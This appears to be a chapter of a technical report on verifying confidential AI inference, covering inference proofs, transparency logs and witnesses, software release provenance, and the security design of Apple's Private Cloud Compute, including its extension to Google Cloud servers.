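With these proofs, the operator still sees the firms' records, because it needs them unencrypted to run the model and create the proof. Cryptographic methods that hide the input from the server are far slower. With Sable, the supplier would also need the full prompt, including the contractor's records, to check a proof. A judge with permission to see both sets of records could check it instead. The firms could also combine the two methods by running the model and creating the proof inside a TEE. An attacker who broke the TEE could then read the records but not forge the proof.

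Proving only a sample of the work takes much less computation. In *IMMACULATE*, an auditor sends requests that look like ordinary ones and asks the provider to prove that it computed a few of the answers correctly. This reduces the server's throughput by about 1 percent. If a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests and each proof has a 1 percent chance of exposing a bad answer, about 3,000 audited requests give a 95 percent chance of catching the provider. The method assumes that a dishonest provider cheats often enough to make cheating worthwhile, so it offers little protection to two firms with a single question.

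Song's FlashProve-Next instead checks random parts of every answer and works with ordinary floating-point models. With its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit from about half to a tenth would require 6.6 times as many samples.

Even a complete proof does not show that a secret model is as large as its owner claims. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes how a provider could pad a small model with trivial weights until it has the size and structure of a large one. Some of the added layers pass their input through unchanged. Others are wide, but only a small part of their width affects the result. The provider commits to the padded model, answers users with the small one, and produces a proof for the padded one when an auditor asks. The proof is valid because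 both models give the same answer.

The attack does not work on public weights, since anyone can inspect them or compare their hash with that of a known model. A hash of secret weights in a TEE has the same weakness as the proof, because a padded file also has a valid root hash. The provider would gain less from the attack in a TEE, because a measured server that runs the file as written has to compute all the padding. The provider could exaggerate the model's size but would not save any computing time. An attested benchmark would help users here too, because padding does not improve a small model's score.

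## How public logs of server software work

An AI service can pass every attestation check and still spy on a single customer, as *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, 2023) describes. The company makes a build of its server software that answers normally but forwards everything the user types to a third party. It signs this build like any other release, perhaps calling it a security update, then runs it in a genuine TEE and sends one user's requests there. A government might force the company to do this.

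If the supplier in the construction dispute were the target, its verifier would receive a valid quote with measurements that match the company's own reference values. The supplier might discover the attack by asking the service's other customers which measurements they see, but it doesn't know who they are.

A transparency log replaces that comparison. The supplier's software accepts a server only if its measurements are in a public log. If the company leaves the special build out of the log, the supplier's software refuses to connect, so the company doesn't receive the customer's data. If the company adds the build, anyone can find the entry, and the company can't withdraw the evidence its signature provides.

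A log lets users connect immediately and lets auditors investigate any release later. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues at Microsoft consider it impossible for users to review all of a cloud service's code before connecting. Such services often change weekly, sometimes urgently to fix a security flaw, and reviewers can miss serious flaws for years.

### Certificate Transparency

The idea comes from the certificates that identify websites. In August 2011, someone used a false certificate for google.com to intercept the connections of users in Iran. Attackers had broken into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that browsers trusted to issue certificates. According to Laurie's *Certificate Transparency*, DigiNotar had known about the break-in for more than a month, and investigators later counted at least 531 fraudulent certificates. The true number may be higher because the company's records were incomplete.

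The false certificate had a valid signature, so the victims' browsers had no reason to reject it, and Google could not see what those browsers received. Under Certificate Transparency, first specified in June 2013, the companies that issue certificates submit them to public logs. Google can then search the logs for google.com certificates that it never requested. Browsers can enforce the system by rejecting certificates without evidence of logging. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

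By 2023, the logs held more than 10 billion certificates, and browser makers had stopped trusting some issuers that broke the rules.

### The hash tree

A user's phone has to check that one entry is in the log without downloading all the others. It also needs a way to notice if the log's operator changes or deletes an old entry. Both checks use a hash tree like the one that protects model weights on disk, except that each hash above the bottom level covers just two hashes below it. Laurie and colleagues define the two kinds of hash as follows, with the inputs joined end to end:

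leaf hash = Hash(0x00, entry)

inner hash = Hash(0x01, left hash, right hash)

The extra byte at the start distinguishes log entries from inner hashes. Without it, an attacker could join two neighboring hashes and present the result as a log entry, because it would have the same hash as their parent node in the tree.

The log's operator regularly signs the root hash in a statement called a *signed tree head*, or checkpoint:

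signed tree head = Sign(number of entries, root, time)

A log with eight entries has this tree, where H(5–6), for example, is the inner hash that covers entries 5 and 6:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | H(1–8) |
| Upper | H(1–4), H(5–8) |
| Lower | H(1–2), H(3–4), H(5–6), H(7–8) |
| Leaves | H(1), H(2), H(3), H(4), H(5), H(6), H(7), H(8) |

Suppose entry 6 is the release that the supplier's server runs. The supplier's software has the entry itself and the signed tree head. To connect the two, it needs an *inclusion proof*, which here consists of three hashes: H(5), H(7–8) and H(1–4). It then computes:

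1. H(6) = Hash(0x00, entry 6)
2. H(5–6) = Hash(0x01, H(5), H(6))
3. H(5–8) = Hash(0x01, H(5–6), H(7–8))
4. H(1–8) = Hash(0x01, H(1–4), H(5–8))

If the result equals the signed root, entry 6 is in the log. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. As with the batch of signed answers, a proof for a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and a proof for 10 billion would need 34.

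A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the supplier saved a tree head when the log had six entries. The old root was:

old root = Hash(0x01, H(1–4), H(5–6))

The log's operator now sends H(1–4), H(5–6) and H(7–8). The supplier's software uses H(1–4) and H(5–6) to recompute the old root, then uses all three to compute the new one:

new root = Hash(0x01, H(1–4), Hash(0x01, H(5–6), H(7–8)))

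If both results match the signed roots, the first six entries are unchanged. If the operator had altered entry 3, H(1–4) would be different, and the operator could not find hashes that produce both roots. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

Certificate logs often first return a signed promise to add a certificate, rather than a proof that they have included it. Sachde (2024) explains in *Preventing transparency log key misuse with confidential computing* that browsers don't check every promise against the log, partly because the queries would reveal which sites a person visits. Instead, browsers require promises from two logs. In one case, people discovered a log's misbehavior only a year after it issued the promise.

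Software logs can avoid this problem because a company can wait briefly before deploying a release. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) therefore advises against using promises. Sigstore is a free public service for signing and logging software, and the newer version of its log returns an inclusion proof instead of a promise. This takes a few seconds, according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*.

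### Split views and rollback

A dishonest log operator can pass both checks by keeping two logs and showing them to different people, which is called a *split view*. *Gyokuro* (2026) gives the example of a certificate log where browsers see a copy containing a malicious certificate and auditors see a copy without it. Each copy is consistent with itself, so every proof succeeds. An AI company could hide a special build in the same way if it ran the log or had the operator's help. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't prevent split views, so users have to trust the operator unless some other mechanism detects them.

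In a *rollback*, the operator shows users an old but genuine version of the log, which might lack a later entry withdrawing a faulty release. An operator can also roll back the software itself by running an old release with a known flaw. That release still has a valid inclusion proof because it is in the log. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest entries that expire, or a daily proof that no newer release has replaced the one in use, which would show users that the software was current within the past day.

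Readers can detect a split view by comparing tree heads. If two tree heads have the same number of entries but different roots, the operator's signatures on both prove that it cheated. If the numbers differ, readers can request a consistency proof, which the operator can't produce for a split view. Engineers call this exchange gossip. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) proposed early protocols for it.

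The log's readers need a communication channel outside the operator's control. *Fortress* (2026) describes the problem for users who can talk only through the server they are trying to audit. The server can show them different logs, then change their messages so that the logs appear to match. The contractor and the supplier could compare tree heads by phone, but the tree heads would match if the operator had shown both of them the copy with the special build. They need to compare tree heads with the people who audit the log.

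### Witnesses

Most users won't compare tree heads, so log designers have given the job to *witnesses*. A witness is an independent server that stores the last tree head it signed for each log. When it receives a new tree head, it checks a consistency proof and signs only if the proof succeeds. An honest witness therefore can't sign both sides of a split view.

The user's software requires signatures from a minimum number of witnesses. If there are M witnesses and the software requires N signatures, two conflicting tree heads need 2N signatures between them. At least this many witnesses must then have signed both:

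dishonest witnesses needed = 2N − M

With 15 witnesses and a minimum of 8 signatures, a single dishonest witness could make a split view possible. With a minimum of 10, five would have to cheat. Each witness also dates its signature, so software that requires recent signatures won't accept an old tree head.

The calculation assumes that users and auditors rely on the same witnesses. If users' software trusts one group of witnesses and auditors' software trusts a separate group, the operator can show each group a different log and get both logs signed without any witness breaking the rules.

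It also assumes that the witnesses are independent. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a post on the transparency-log site transparency.dev, reports that custodians around the world were running 15 ArmoredWitness devices, which are small purpose-built computers with open-source hardware and software. But Google's TrustFabric team backs all of them. The post calls for more organizations to run witnesses.

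A stolen witness key is also difficult to detect because witnesses keep no history of the tree heads they sign, whereas anyone can compare a log's promises with its contents. *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing*, from transparency.dev, describes a prototype that runs a witness in a TEE on Google Cloud and lets only one published version of the software use the key.

Witness networks are still at an early stage. In 2026, TrustFabric had public witnesses for testing, and it and IPng, an independent operator, were each still preparing one for production. Sigstore added support for witnesses to its newer log software in November 2025. It had planned to make that version the default for signing but has since decided to keep the older one as the default for the foreseeable future.

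### Running the log in a TEE

The log itself can run in a TEE, so that the operator can't alter the log's software or use its signing key for anything else. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues built such a log with Intel's SGX. Several enclaves keep copies of the log and agree on each new entry, and a group of organizations votes on changes to the rules. The log also records updates to its own code. It could register 1,550 entries per second, far more than software releases require.

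This reduces the need for witnesses, but users then depend on the same kind of hardware as the servers they want to check. Someone who extracts an SGX key with a physical attack could run a false log that passes attestation.

The TEE also has to protect data it stores outside its own memory. Sachde describes an attack on a log that keeps its entries in an ordinary database. The operator stops outsiders from reading the log, submits an entry, and receives a promise signed by the genuine software. It then restores the database from an earlier copy and lets outsiders read again, which leaves it with a valid promise for an entry that is no longer in the log.

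Even when each log is secure, an operator can start two that both run the approved software and pass attestation but hold different entries. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* addresses this problem in a system that logs disclosures of user data. Each log creates its own key pair inside its TEE, and the AI server is tied to one log's public key. Users check that the log they read has that key. A log of software releases would need a similar rule, such as building the same log key into every user's software.

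### Who has to read the log

None of these checks shows that a release is safe. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* compares a log that nobody reads to security cameras that nobody watches. The recordings may help explain a theft afterwards, but they won't stop it. Someone has to run a *monitor*, a program that downloads new entries and looks for suspicious ones. The monitor must download every entry, even if its operator cares about only one company, because an ordinary log cannot prove that its search results are complete.

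The monitor also needs to recognize a bad entry. Google can recognize a bad google.com certificate because it knows which ones it requested. In Sigstore, each entry links a signature to an identity, such as an email account, and only the owner of that identity knows whether the signature is authorized. If a thief stole an AI company's signing key and used it to release altered software, the company could find the false entry and warn its users.

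This doesn't work when the company itself made the special build. An outsider sees one more hash with a valid signature, which looks the same as a routine update. There may be indirect signs, such as two entries with the same version number or a release at an unusual time. To learn more, the outsider needs the program or its source code.

A log of releases also doesn't record which users receive which release. The 2024 transparency framework warns that an attacker could log a good and a bad version, then time the updates so that only certain users get the bad one. Most users accept any release in the log. The two firms can protect themselves by agreeing on one exact release and rejecting all others, including those in the log.

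Even a careful monitor may find the special build too late. Laurie and colleagues state that certificate logs do not prevent false certificates. In the construction dispute, the special build could copy the supplier's cost records within seconds, while an auditor might take weeks to find it. The records would already have been copied by then, though the log would help the supplier prove what happened.

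Beforehand, users rely on the company's fear of discovery. That fear is probably a strong deterrent for a large provider whose customers could leave, but a weak one for a reseller that plans to close soon. Users could wait for an auditor to approve each release, but this would also delay security fixes. As a compromise, the framework suggests that the company include in the log entry a signed promise of an outside audit by a certain date.

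### From source code to the user's check

Google's Project Oak, a research project on confidential computing, was an early example of a complete release process. Google and *Release Transparency for Confidential Computing*, a document from the project, describe these steps:

1. The developers publish the source code, and each version has its own hash.
2. An automated service builds the program. It signs a *provenance statement* that identifies the source version, the tools, the build command and the hash of the finished program.
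3. Oak's release software checks this statement. For example, it compares the build command with a list of permitted terms to make sure that the build didn't use a malicious tool.
4. If the checks succeed, the Oak team signs an *endorsement* of the program's hash, and the endorsement goes into a public log.
5. When a user connects, the server sends its attestation report, the endorsement and an inclusion proof. The user's software checks the signatures and the proof, then confirms that the report and the endorsement contain the same hash.

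The build service runs on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, so Google can't simply write a false provenance statement for its own software. However, an attacker who took control of the build service could write one.

Binder's *Binary Transparency via Endorsements* describes a more recent version from the Oak team. Its endorsements expire, which limits the use of old releases. They also contain specific claims about the program that outsiders can test and possibly disprove. The signatures go into Rekor, Sigstore's log.

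With Sigstore, developers don't have to protect a signing key for years. As Evan Anderson of the software company Stacklok explains, the developer's signing tool creates a temporary key pair, and Sigstore's certificate issuer, Fulcio, issues a short-lived certificate linking the public key to the developer's identity. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signature, and a timestamp shows that the developer signed while the certificate was valid. The identity can also belong to an automated build on GitHub, so users can require that a release came from a particular build process.

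In a working service, the user's software makes the final comparison automatically, as Tinfoil's *Understanding Verifiability* explains. A mistake in that comparison can make the log useless. GitLab's security notice *Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* (January 2026) described such a flaw in Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing and checking software. With some settings, Cosign accepted a genuine log entry that belonged to a different program. An attacker with a developer's stolen key could sign malicious software and attach any valid entry, and the log would have no record of the malicious software's signature. Cosign's developers had fixed the same problem before but accidentally reintroduced it when they reorganized the code.

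### When outsiders cannot rebuild or inspect the software

A log entry may contain only a hash, so its value depends on what else the company publishes:

| What the company publishes | What an outsider can find out |
|---|---|
| Hash only | When the release entered the log, and whether a server runs it |
| Hash and finished program | Also what the program does, by running it and taking it apart |
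| Hash and source code, without a reproducible build | What the source code does, but not whether the program came from it |
| Hash and source code, with a reproducible build | What the source code does, and that the program came from it |

If a build isn't reproducible, an auditor who compiles the source gets a different hash from the one in the log. The auditor can't tell from the hash whether the difference comes from something harmless, such as a date the compiler stored in the file, or from a hidden backdoor. The auditor then has to rely on the provenance statement and on whoever runs the build service.

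Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues propose running the build in a TEE, which signs a report of the tools and code it used. They tested this on several large open-source projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL, and changed only a few lines of each project's build instructions. They still prefer reproducible builds, because an auditor can repeat the build and prove that the service cheated. Rebuilding takes too much time and computing power for Oak to do it before every endorsement, but a single outsider who repeats the build can expose a false endorsement.

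A reproducible build shows only that the program matches its source. Everyone who uses the same compromised compiler will get the same compromised program, so auditors also have to check the build tools. Auditors can also miss flaws in the source code. Heartbleed and Log4Shell, two serious flaws, were both in widely used open-source code.

A company that publishes only a hash has committed itself to the release, but a suspicious auditor has nothing to examine. The company could refuse to hand over the program or claim to have deleted it. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues therefore suggest that a log reject entries unless the company has stored the program somewhere outside its control where auditors can read it.

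A company can do this without publishing its source code. Researchers can study the finished program, as Apple allows with its AI server software, although this is slower than reading the source. The company could also show the source privately to an outside auditor, who builds the program, confirms its hash and adds a signed review to the log. The contractor and the supplier could then require a release reviewed by an auditor they choose, but they would have to trust that auditor's judgment because they couldn't read the source themselves.

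## How Apple's Private Cloud Compute checks a server before sending a request

iPhones, iPads and Macs run small AI models themselves and send harder tasks to Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers. Before a device sends a request, it checks that each server it might use runs software listed in Apple's public log.

Suppose a manager at the supplier asks an iPhone to summarize a long email about the construction delay. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Apple's AI features on a Mac, in which summarizing an email used PCC and proofreading a text did not. The device makes this choice without telling the user, and no setting limits it to local models. The manager may therefore not know that the email is leaving the phone, so the phone's software has to do all the checking of the server.

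### Apple's five requirements

In 2024, Apple set five requirements for the system:

1. Stateless computation: the server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterward, even in logs.
2. Enforceable guarantees: technical limits enforce the privacy rules, and these limits can't depend on outside equipment such as a load balancer.
3. No privileged runtime access: Apple's staff have no special way into a running server, even during an outage.
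4. Non-targetability: an attacker can't go after one chosen user without attacking the whole system.
5. Verifiable transparency: researchers can inspect the server software and confirm that the same software handles real requests.

To meet the third requirement, Apple removed tools that administrators normally depend on. The servers have no remote shell, which would let an engineer run commands from another computer, and no general-purpose logging. The only log messages and metrics that can leave a server are those Apple has defined and reviewed in advance.

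The fourth requirement addresses a threat that Intel and AMD exclude. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might extract data from a server while it is working. It tries to make such attacks expensive and to prevent a successful attacker from choosing whose requests reach the compromised server.

### Anonymous tokens

Apple has to stop strangers from using its servers for free, but with an ordinary login it would know who sent each request. PCC instead uses *blind signatures*, which let Apple sign a token without seeing it. The phone disguises the token with a random factor, Apple signs the disguised token, and the phone removes the factor.

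In an example with very small numbers, Apple's private key is 7. To sign a number, Apple raises it to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the 3rd power and again keeping the remainder after dividing by 33.

1. The phone picks the token 5 and the random factor 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends 7 to Apple.
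2. Apple signs it: 7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves 28.
3. The phone divides 28 by its factor of 2 and gets 14, a valid signature for the token 5.
4. When the phone later spends the token, Apple's gateway checks it: 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5.

Apple saw 7 and 28 when it signed, but sees 5 and 14 when the phone uses the token. Apple can't match the two pairs because it doesn't know the random factor. In practice, keys have hundreds of digits, and the phone hashes the token before disguising it.

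Dittmar and colleagues describe how a phone gets its tokens in two rounds. First, the phone identifies itself to an Apple service and receives a long-lived token showing that it is allowed to use PCC. It then exchanges proof of that token for a batch of one-time tokens from a second service, which can't link the long-lived token to the user. The second service limits how many tokens each device gets. AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*, based on a talk by the security entrepreneur Jonathan Mortensen, compares the tokens to arcade coins, which carry no record of who bought them. The comparison fits the design, but Dittmar and colleagues also found flaws in how Apple handles the tokens.

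The phone's internet address could still identify the manager, so the phone sends its traffic through a relay that another company operates (Mortensen names Cloudflare). The relay sees the address but can't read the request, while Apple's equipment receives the request without the address. If Apple and the relay company shared their records, they could match the address to the request.

### From candidate servers to an answer

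With a token ready, the phone handles the manager's request as follows.

1. The phone asks Apple's load balancer for servers, again through the relay. The load balancer picks a small group that are likely to be free. The phone receives an *attestation bundle* for each one, with evidence about its software and a public key.
2. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares its measurements with the releases in the public log.
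3. The phone encrypts the request with a new key. The request consists of the email, the instruction to summarize it, the name of the model and its settings.
4. The phone encrypts that key separately to the public key of each server that passed the check.
5. The phone sends everything through the relay with a one-time token attached. Apple's gateway checks the token and passes the request to a server.
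6. The server recovers the key, decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the summary. It then deletes the data.

If K is the new key, the third and fourth steps produce:

encrypted request = Encrypt(K, request)

encrypted key for server A = Encrypt(public key of A, K)

If the load balancer offers servers A, B and C, but B runs a release that is missing from the log, the phone encrypts K for A and C only. A compromised gateway could still forward the request to B, but B couldn't recover K and so couldn't read the email. The check works even if an attacker controls Apple's gateway and load balancer, because neither holds a key to the request.

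Encrypting to a small group also limits the damage from a compromised server. If each phone encrypts to n servers chosen at random from a fleet of N, then:

share of requests that one server can decrypt = n / N

If 20 of 10,000 servers can decrypt each request (numbers invented for this example), any one server can decrypt an average of 0.2 percent of requests. An attacker with one compromised server would need the manager to send about 500 requests, on average, to get one the server could decrypt, and would also have to intercept that request. An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could offer the compromised server more often. Apple says outsiders can audit the selection statistically, because a server that appears far more often than expected by chance would stand out.

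Dittmar and colleagues point out that encryption can't force a server to delete data it has decrypted. Deletion therefore depends entirely on the server's software, which is why the phone checks that software before sending a request. The program that runs the model deletes each request's data when it finishes, and the server regularly restarts the processes that handle user data in case anything remains in memory. The server also encrypts its disk with a random key that it replaces at every reboot, so nobody can read the old data afterward.

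Newer features complicate deletion. A July 2026 copy of the contents page of Apple's *Private Cloud Compute Security Guide*, from the document-tracking service ConductAtlas, lists an agent that holds conversations over a lasting connection with "bounded cross-request state". The server presumably keeps some data for these conversations until the session ends.

### How a server gets its identity

An impostor could copy the measurements of a published release, so the phone also needs proof that they come from a genuine PCC server. Apple's own servers use chips with a Secure Enclave, a separate processor that holds secret keys and doesn't release them to the rest of the chip. Each server's identity key depends on a unique secret inside its Secure Enclave.

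Apple certifies this key only after inspecting the server. During manufacture, it takes high-resolution images of the components, seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. At the data center, several Apple teams check the server again while an observer from outside the company watches.

Ernst & Young's audit of this process, *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), includes Apple's description of how it issues the certificates. Apple keeps the signing keys in offline hardware. Each signing session requires people from three separate Apple teams and can cover thousands of servers. A software toolkit runs five checks on each server, and a server that fails any of them gets no certificate. The toolkit also compares the software running on each server with the public log and confirms that the offline hardware has issued no certificates outside these sessions.

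The inspections matter because Apple keeps some of its servers in space rented from Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, and relies on these companies for physical security. Ernst & Young did not examine those companies' controls.

### What the attestation covers

An ordinary confidential VM measures its startup software, which can then load programs that the measurements don't cover. Apple avoids this by allowing a PCC server to run only code on a fixed list. Apple signs the list and approves it for that particular server, and the Secure Enclave loads it so that nobody can change it while the server is running. The attestation can therefore cover all the code on the server. The fixed list also makes old startup measurements more reliable, because an attacker who breaks in later can't install a new program, though they could still misuse one already on the list.

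Some tasks need several servers. According to the Guide's contents page, PCC servers check each other's attestations "on behalf of a user's device". The phone checks the first server, then relies on that server's software to check the others. A fault in the first server's checking code could therefore expose the request to a machine that the phone would have rejected. A confidential VM that checks its own GPU has the same weakness.

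Apple has disclosed much less about model files. In its 2024 description, Apple covers them in one sentence, where it writes that "all code and model assets" have the same protection as the Signed System Volume, the feature that protects system files on a Mac. The feature builds a tree of hashes over the files and signs the root, much as dm-verity protects the weights on Tinfoil's servers. If PCC uses the feature in the same way, a server should reject any weights altered without Apple's approval.

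Apple's promise to log the measurements of all code is weaker than showing users which weights produced an answer. The description of that promise doesn't say that each log entry includes a hash of the model. The Guide also has a chapter on settings and "cloud-distributed assets" that can affect a server while it runs, so some files reach servers separately from the main software. Even if the hash were logged, outsiders would learn little from it without a copy of the weights, and Apple's research tools come with demonstration models.

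The published evidence supports the claim that a PCC server runs a model Apple approved, but it doesn't show that a user can identify the model or notice when Apple replaces it. PCC would therefore not settle the construction dispute, even if Apple opened it to outside developers.

### Apple's log and what it publishes

Each entry in Apple's log represents a release of the server software and commits Apple to that release's measurements. An appendix to the Guide describes how to derive a release from a server's secure boot ticket, the signed file that determines which software the server may start. This process puts the ticket into a standard form, so servers with the same release produce the same value. Applications come in separate signed packages, which another appendix lists.

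Apple promises to publish the finished programs for every release within 90 days of adding the release to the log, or when the relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. A release could therefore handle requests for up to three months before researchers can examine it.

Before sending data, a phone checks that the server's software is listed in the public log, but not that Apple has published the programs themselves. Apple describes publication as an enforceable guarantee because phones send data only to servers with listed software. However, if Apple logged a release and never published its programs, phones would still accept servers running it. Researchers would notice the missing programs once the 90-day deadline for publishing them had passed, but by then users would already have sent their data.

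Apple also publishes part of the source code. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the October 2024 announcement of its research tools, names four projects:

- CloudAttestation, which creates and checks the servers' attestations
- Thimble, which includes the program on the user's device that enforces the check against the log
- splunkloggingd, which filters the log messages that can leave a server
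- srd_tools, which contains the research tools themselves

The code Apple has released covers some of the most important checks, but its license allows only limited use, and Dittmar and colleagues note that researchers can't reproduce the builds. To be certain what the servers do, researchers therefore have to analyze the finished programs. This work is slower because the programs contain no symbols, the names that programmers give to a program's parts.

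Apple's Virtual Research Environment lets researchers run the server software in a virtual machine on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. They can use it to list releases, download them, test the log's consistency, and change the software to see how it behaves. Most of the software is the same as on a real server, although Apple adapted the startup process and the kernel. Apple also publishes the startup code and the Secure Enclave's firmware without encryption, which it had not done for any earlier platform. It offers up to $1 million for a remote attack on users' requests and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover.

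### The move to Google Cloud

In June 2026, Apple announced that its most demanding AI tasks, such as complex reasoning and agents that use tools, would run on servers in Google's data centers. The models are Apple's, built with technology from Google's Gemini. This put users' requests on machines owned by a company with its own AI business, and those machines use Intel processors and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs instead of Apple's chips.

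The servers combine TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode with Titan, a security chip that Google designed and uses throughout its data centers. Titan helps check the hardware and startup process of the physical server that runs the VM.

Confidential computing normally treats the host as hostile and leaves the host's software out of the user's attestation. Apple counts every layer from the firmware to the AI application as part of the trusted computing base, and applies its rules on transparency and administrator access to all of them, rather than relying on the VM's isolation alone. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), reporting on a talk by Apple's security chief Ivan Krstić, confirms that attestation covers both the host and the VM.

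Adding the host to the trusted computing base gives users more software to trust, but it also helps protect against attacks that TDX doesn't fully prevent. For example, someone who controls the host can attempt side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as the timing of memory accesses. Attacks like these are harder to start if the attestation shows that the host runs known software with no way in for administrators. The VM's isolation remains as a second barrier.

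Google and Apple developed the host software together and made it open source, according to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla. Researchers can therefore read its source code, whereas they have to reverse-engineer most of the software on Apple's own servers. They still need a way to match the source code to the programs that Google runs, and Apple has promised to publish all the binaries.

Inside the VMs, Apple uses several security measures from its own servers. Incoming data is first read by a separate process, since a malicious request could exploit a programming mistake at that step. The server frequently restarts the software that runs the model. Apple keeps the keys that decrypt requests in a separate confidential VM that has no contact with outside data, so an attacker who takes over the AI software doesn't automatically get them.

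### Two roots of trust and a hardware ledger

TEE.fail showed that a single stolen Intel key is enough to forge an attestation that relies on Intel alone. Apple's remedy is to require at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if someone compromised it. If the two vendors are Intel and Google, for example, the rule is:

accept the server only if Intel's evidence AND Google's evidence are valid

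An attacker with a stolen Intel key would then also need false evidence from a Titan chip. Apple's announcement doesn't state which two vendors vouch for each component, or whether the phone checks both signatures itself. If a service checked them and gave the phone only the result, that service would become another single point of failure.

Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC's fleet. Like the software log, it is append-only and cryptographically verifiable. Apple presents it as a defense against supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a server or swaps its parts before installation. The ledger could also serve as a list of approved processors, like those that blockchain projects adopted after TEE.fail. Apple hasn't said whether phones check the ledger or whether the public can read it.

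Apple needs Google's cooperation to know which hardware is installed, because Google owns the buildings, designed Titan, and employs the people who install and repair the servers. InfoQ (2026) therefore probably overstates Apple's independence when it interprets the ledger as a sign that Apple tracks every part itself instead of relying on Google's attestation.

### Which failures the design would survive

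Judging by Apple's description, a single failure on the Google servers would have these consequences:

| What fails | What still protects the request |
|---|---|
| The relay company records users' addresses | It can't decrypt the requests |
| Someone steals an Intel attestation key | The second vendor's evidence, and possibly the hardware ledger |
| A flaw in TDX lets the host read a VM's memory | An attacker first has to take control of the checked host software |
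| Someone taps the memory of an approved server | The attacker can't choose whose requests arrive |
| Apple's server software has a serious flaw | Isolation between its parts, if the flaw doesn't bypass it |
| Apple approves a harmful release | Nothing beforehand, though the log keeps a record |

The second and fourth cases both involve physical attacks but have very different outcomes. A forger with a stolen key has to produce false evidence, which a second root of trust can expose. Someone who attaches an interposer to an approved server could try to recover the keys that protect requests while all the evidence stayed genuine. Moving these keys to a separate VM doesn't prevent this, because that VM has the same kind of memory encryption. The remaining defenses are Google's guards and the difficulty of directing a particular user's requests to that server.

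The two roots also give less protection against Google. Google controls Titan and has physical access to the Intel processors, so a dishonest Google could in principle steal an Intel key and produce matching Titan evidence. It would also have to get past the hardware ledger, perhaps by using a server that Apple had already approved. The two roots are much closer to independent when the attacker is an outsider or a single dishonest technician.

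A second root doesn't help if the approved software is faulty. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a flaw in PCC's own code, CVE-2026-20685, for which Apple paid $150,000. A server with such a flaw still passes attestation because it runs exactly the software in the log.

*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) observes that the Google version adds independent roots of trust but also expands the set of vendors, firmware and supply chains users must trust. To forge an attestation, an attacker has to defeat the roots of trust of two vendors, but stealing data takes only one serious flaw in any part that handles it unencrypted. Those parts now include Intel's processor, NVIDIA's GPU and Apple's software, whereas Apple made both the chip and the software in the original servers.

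At a conference in June, Krstić presented a four-level scale for the security of cloud AI. The second-highest level requires public transparency and non-targetability, and the highest adds defenses against side channels and tampered hardware. Apple says it kept to its highest standards on Google's servers. But Apple wrote the scale, so this is a statement of what it intended to build. Outsiders need the new servers' software and documentation to test whether Apple built it.

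### Whether the promised protections have arrived

When Apple announced the Google servers, it said they would gradually gain the full set of protections during that summer's preview. It also promised an update to the Security Guide and details of a research program later in 2026, including access to live servers in a special research mode. Two weeks later, Google described the same components in *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) but gave no date for completing the protections.

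ConductAtlas' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide* (2026) recorded a longer contents page in the Guide on July 7 and another small change on August 14. No chapter on the July page mentions Google Cloud in its title or short description, although a general chapter such as "Hardware Integrity" could cover it. The August version was still in place on October 21, when ConductAtlas last captured the page. These records cover only the Guide's opening page, so they would not show a change inside a chapter.

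There was thus no visible sign of the promised update by late October, but Apple may have published it elsewhere, and its own deadline was the end of the year. It is also unclear whether the new servers now have all the protections. Until Apple confirms that they do and researchers can examine them, the June description is best treated as a design Apple has committed to, with less evidence behind it than there is for the servers with Apple's own chips.

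### The trust that remains in Apple

NVIDIA promises that nobody, "not even the system's builders", can look at users' data on the Google servers. The promise holds only if Apple is honest and careful, because Apple controls most of the steps a user's phone relies on.

Apple writes the phone software that checks the servers. An update could make the phone skip the check or accept a second list of releases that the public never sees. Researchers can reverse-engineer the phone's software, so Apple would risk discovery if it sent such an update to everyone. They would be much less likely to notice one sent to only one phone.

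Apple also decides which software the servers may run. On the Google servers, this protects users from Google, since a phone won't accept a program that Apple hasn't approved, but it doesn't protect them from Apple. A release that copied users' requests would have to appear in the log, but researchers might wait up to 90 days for the program and then need more time to find the code that copies them.

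The certificates may be the most sensitive point. Apple could create an identity key on an ordinary computer, certify it as belonging to a PCC server, and use it to sign the measurements of a harmless published release. Phones would accept the computer as genuine, and the software log would contain nothing suspicious. Mortensen raises a similar concern about insecure key generation, as a hypothetical, not an accusation. Requiring three teams to take part makes this hard for a few dishonest employees, but all three teams work for Apple. Such a forgery could be harder with the Google servers because Apple doesn't hold Intel's or Google's keys, but only if phones check those companies' signatures themselves.

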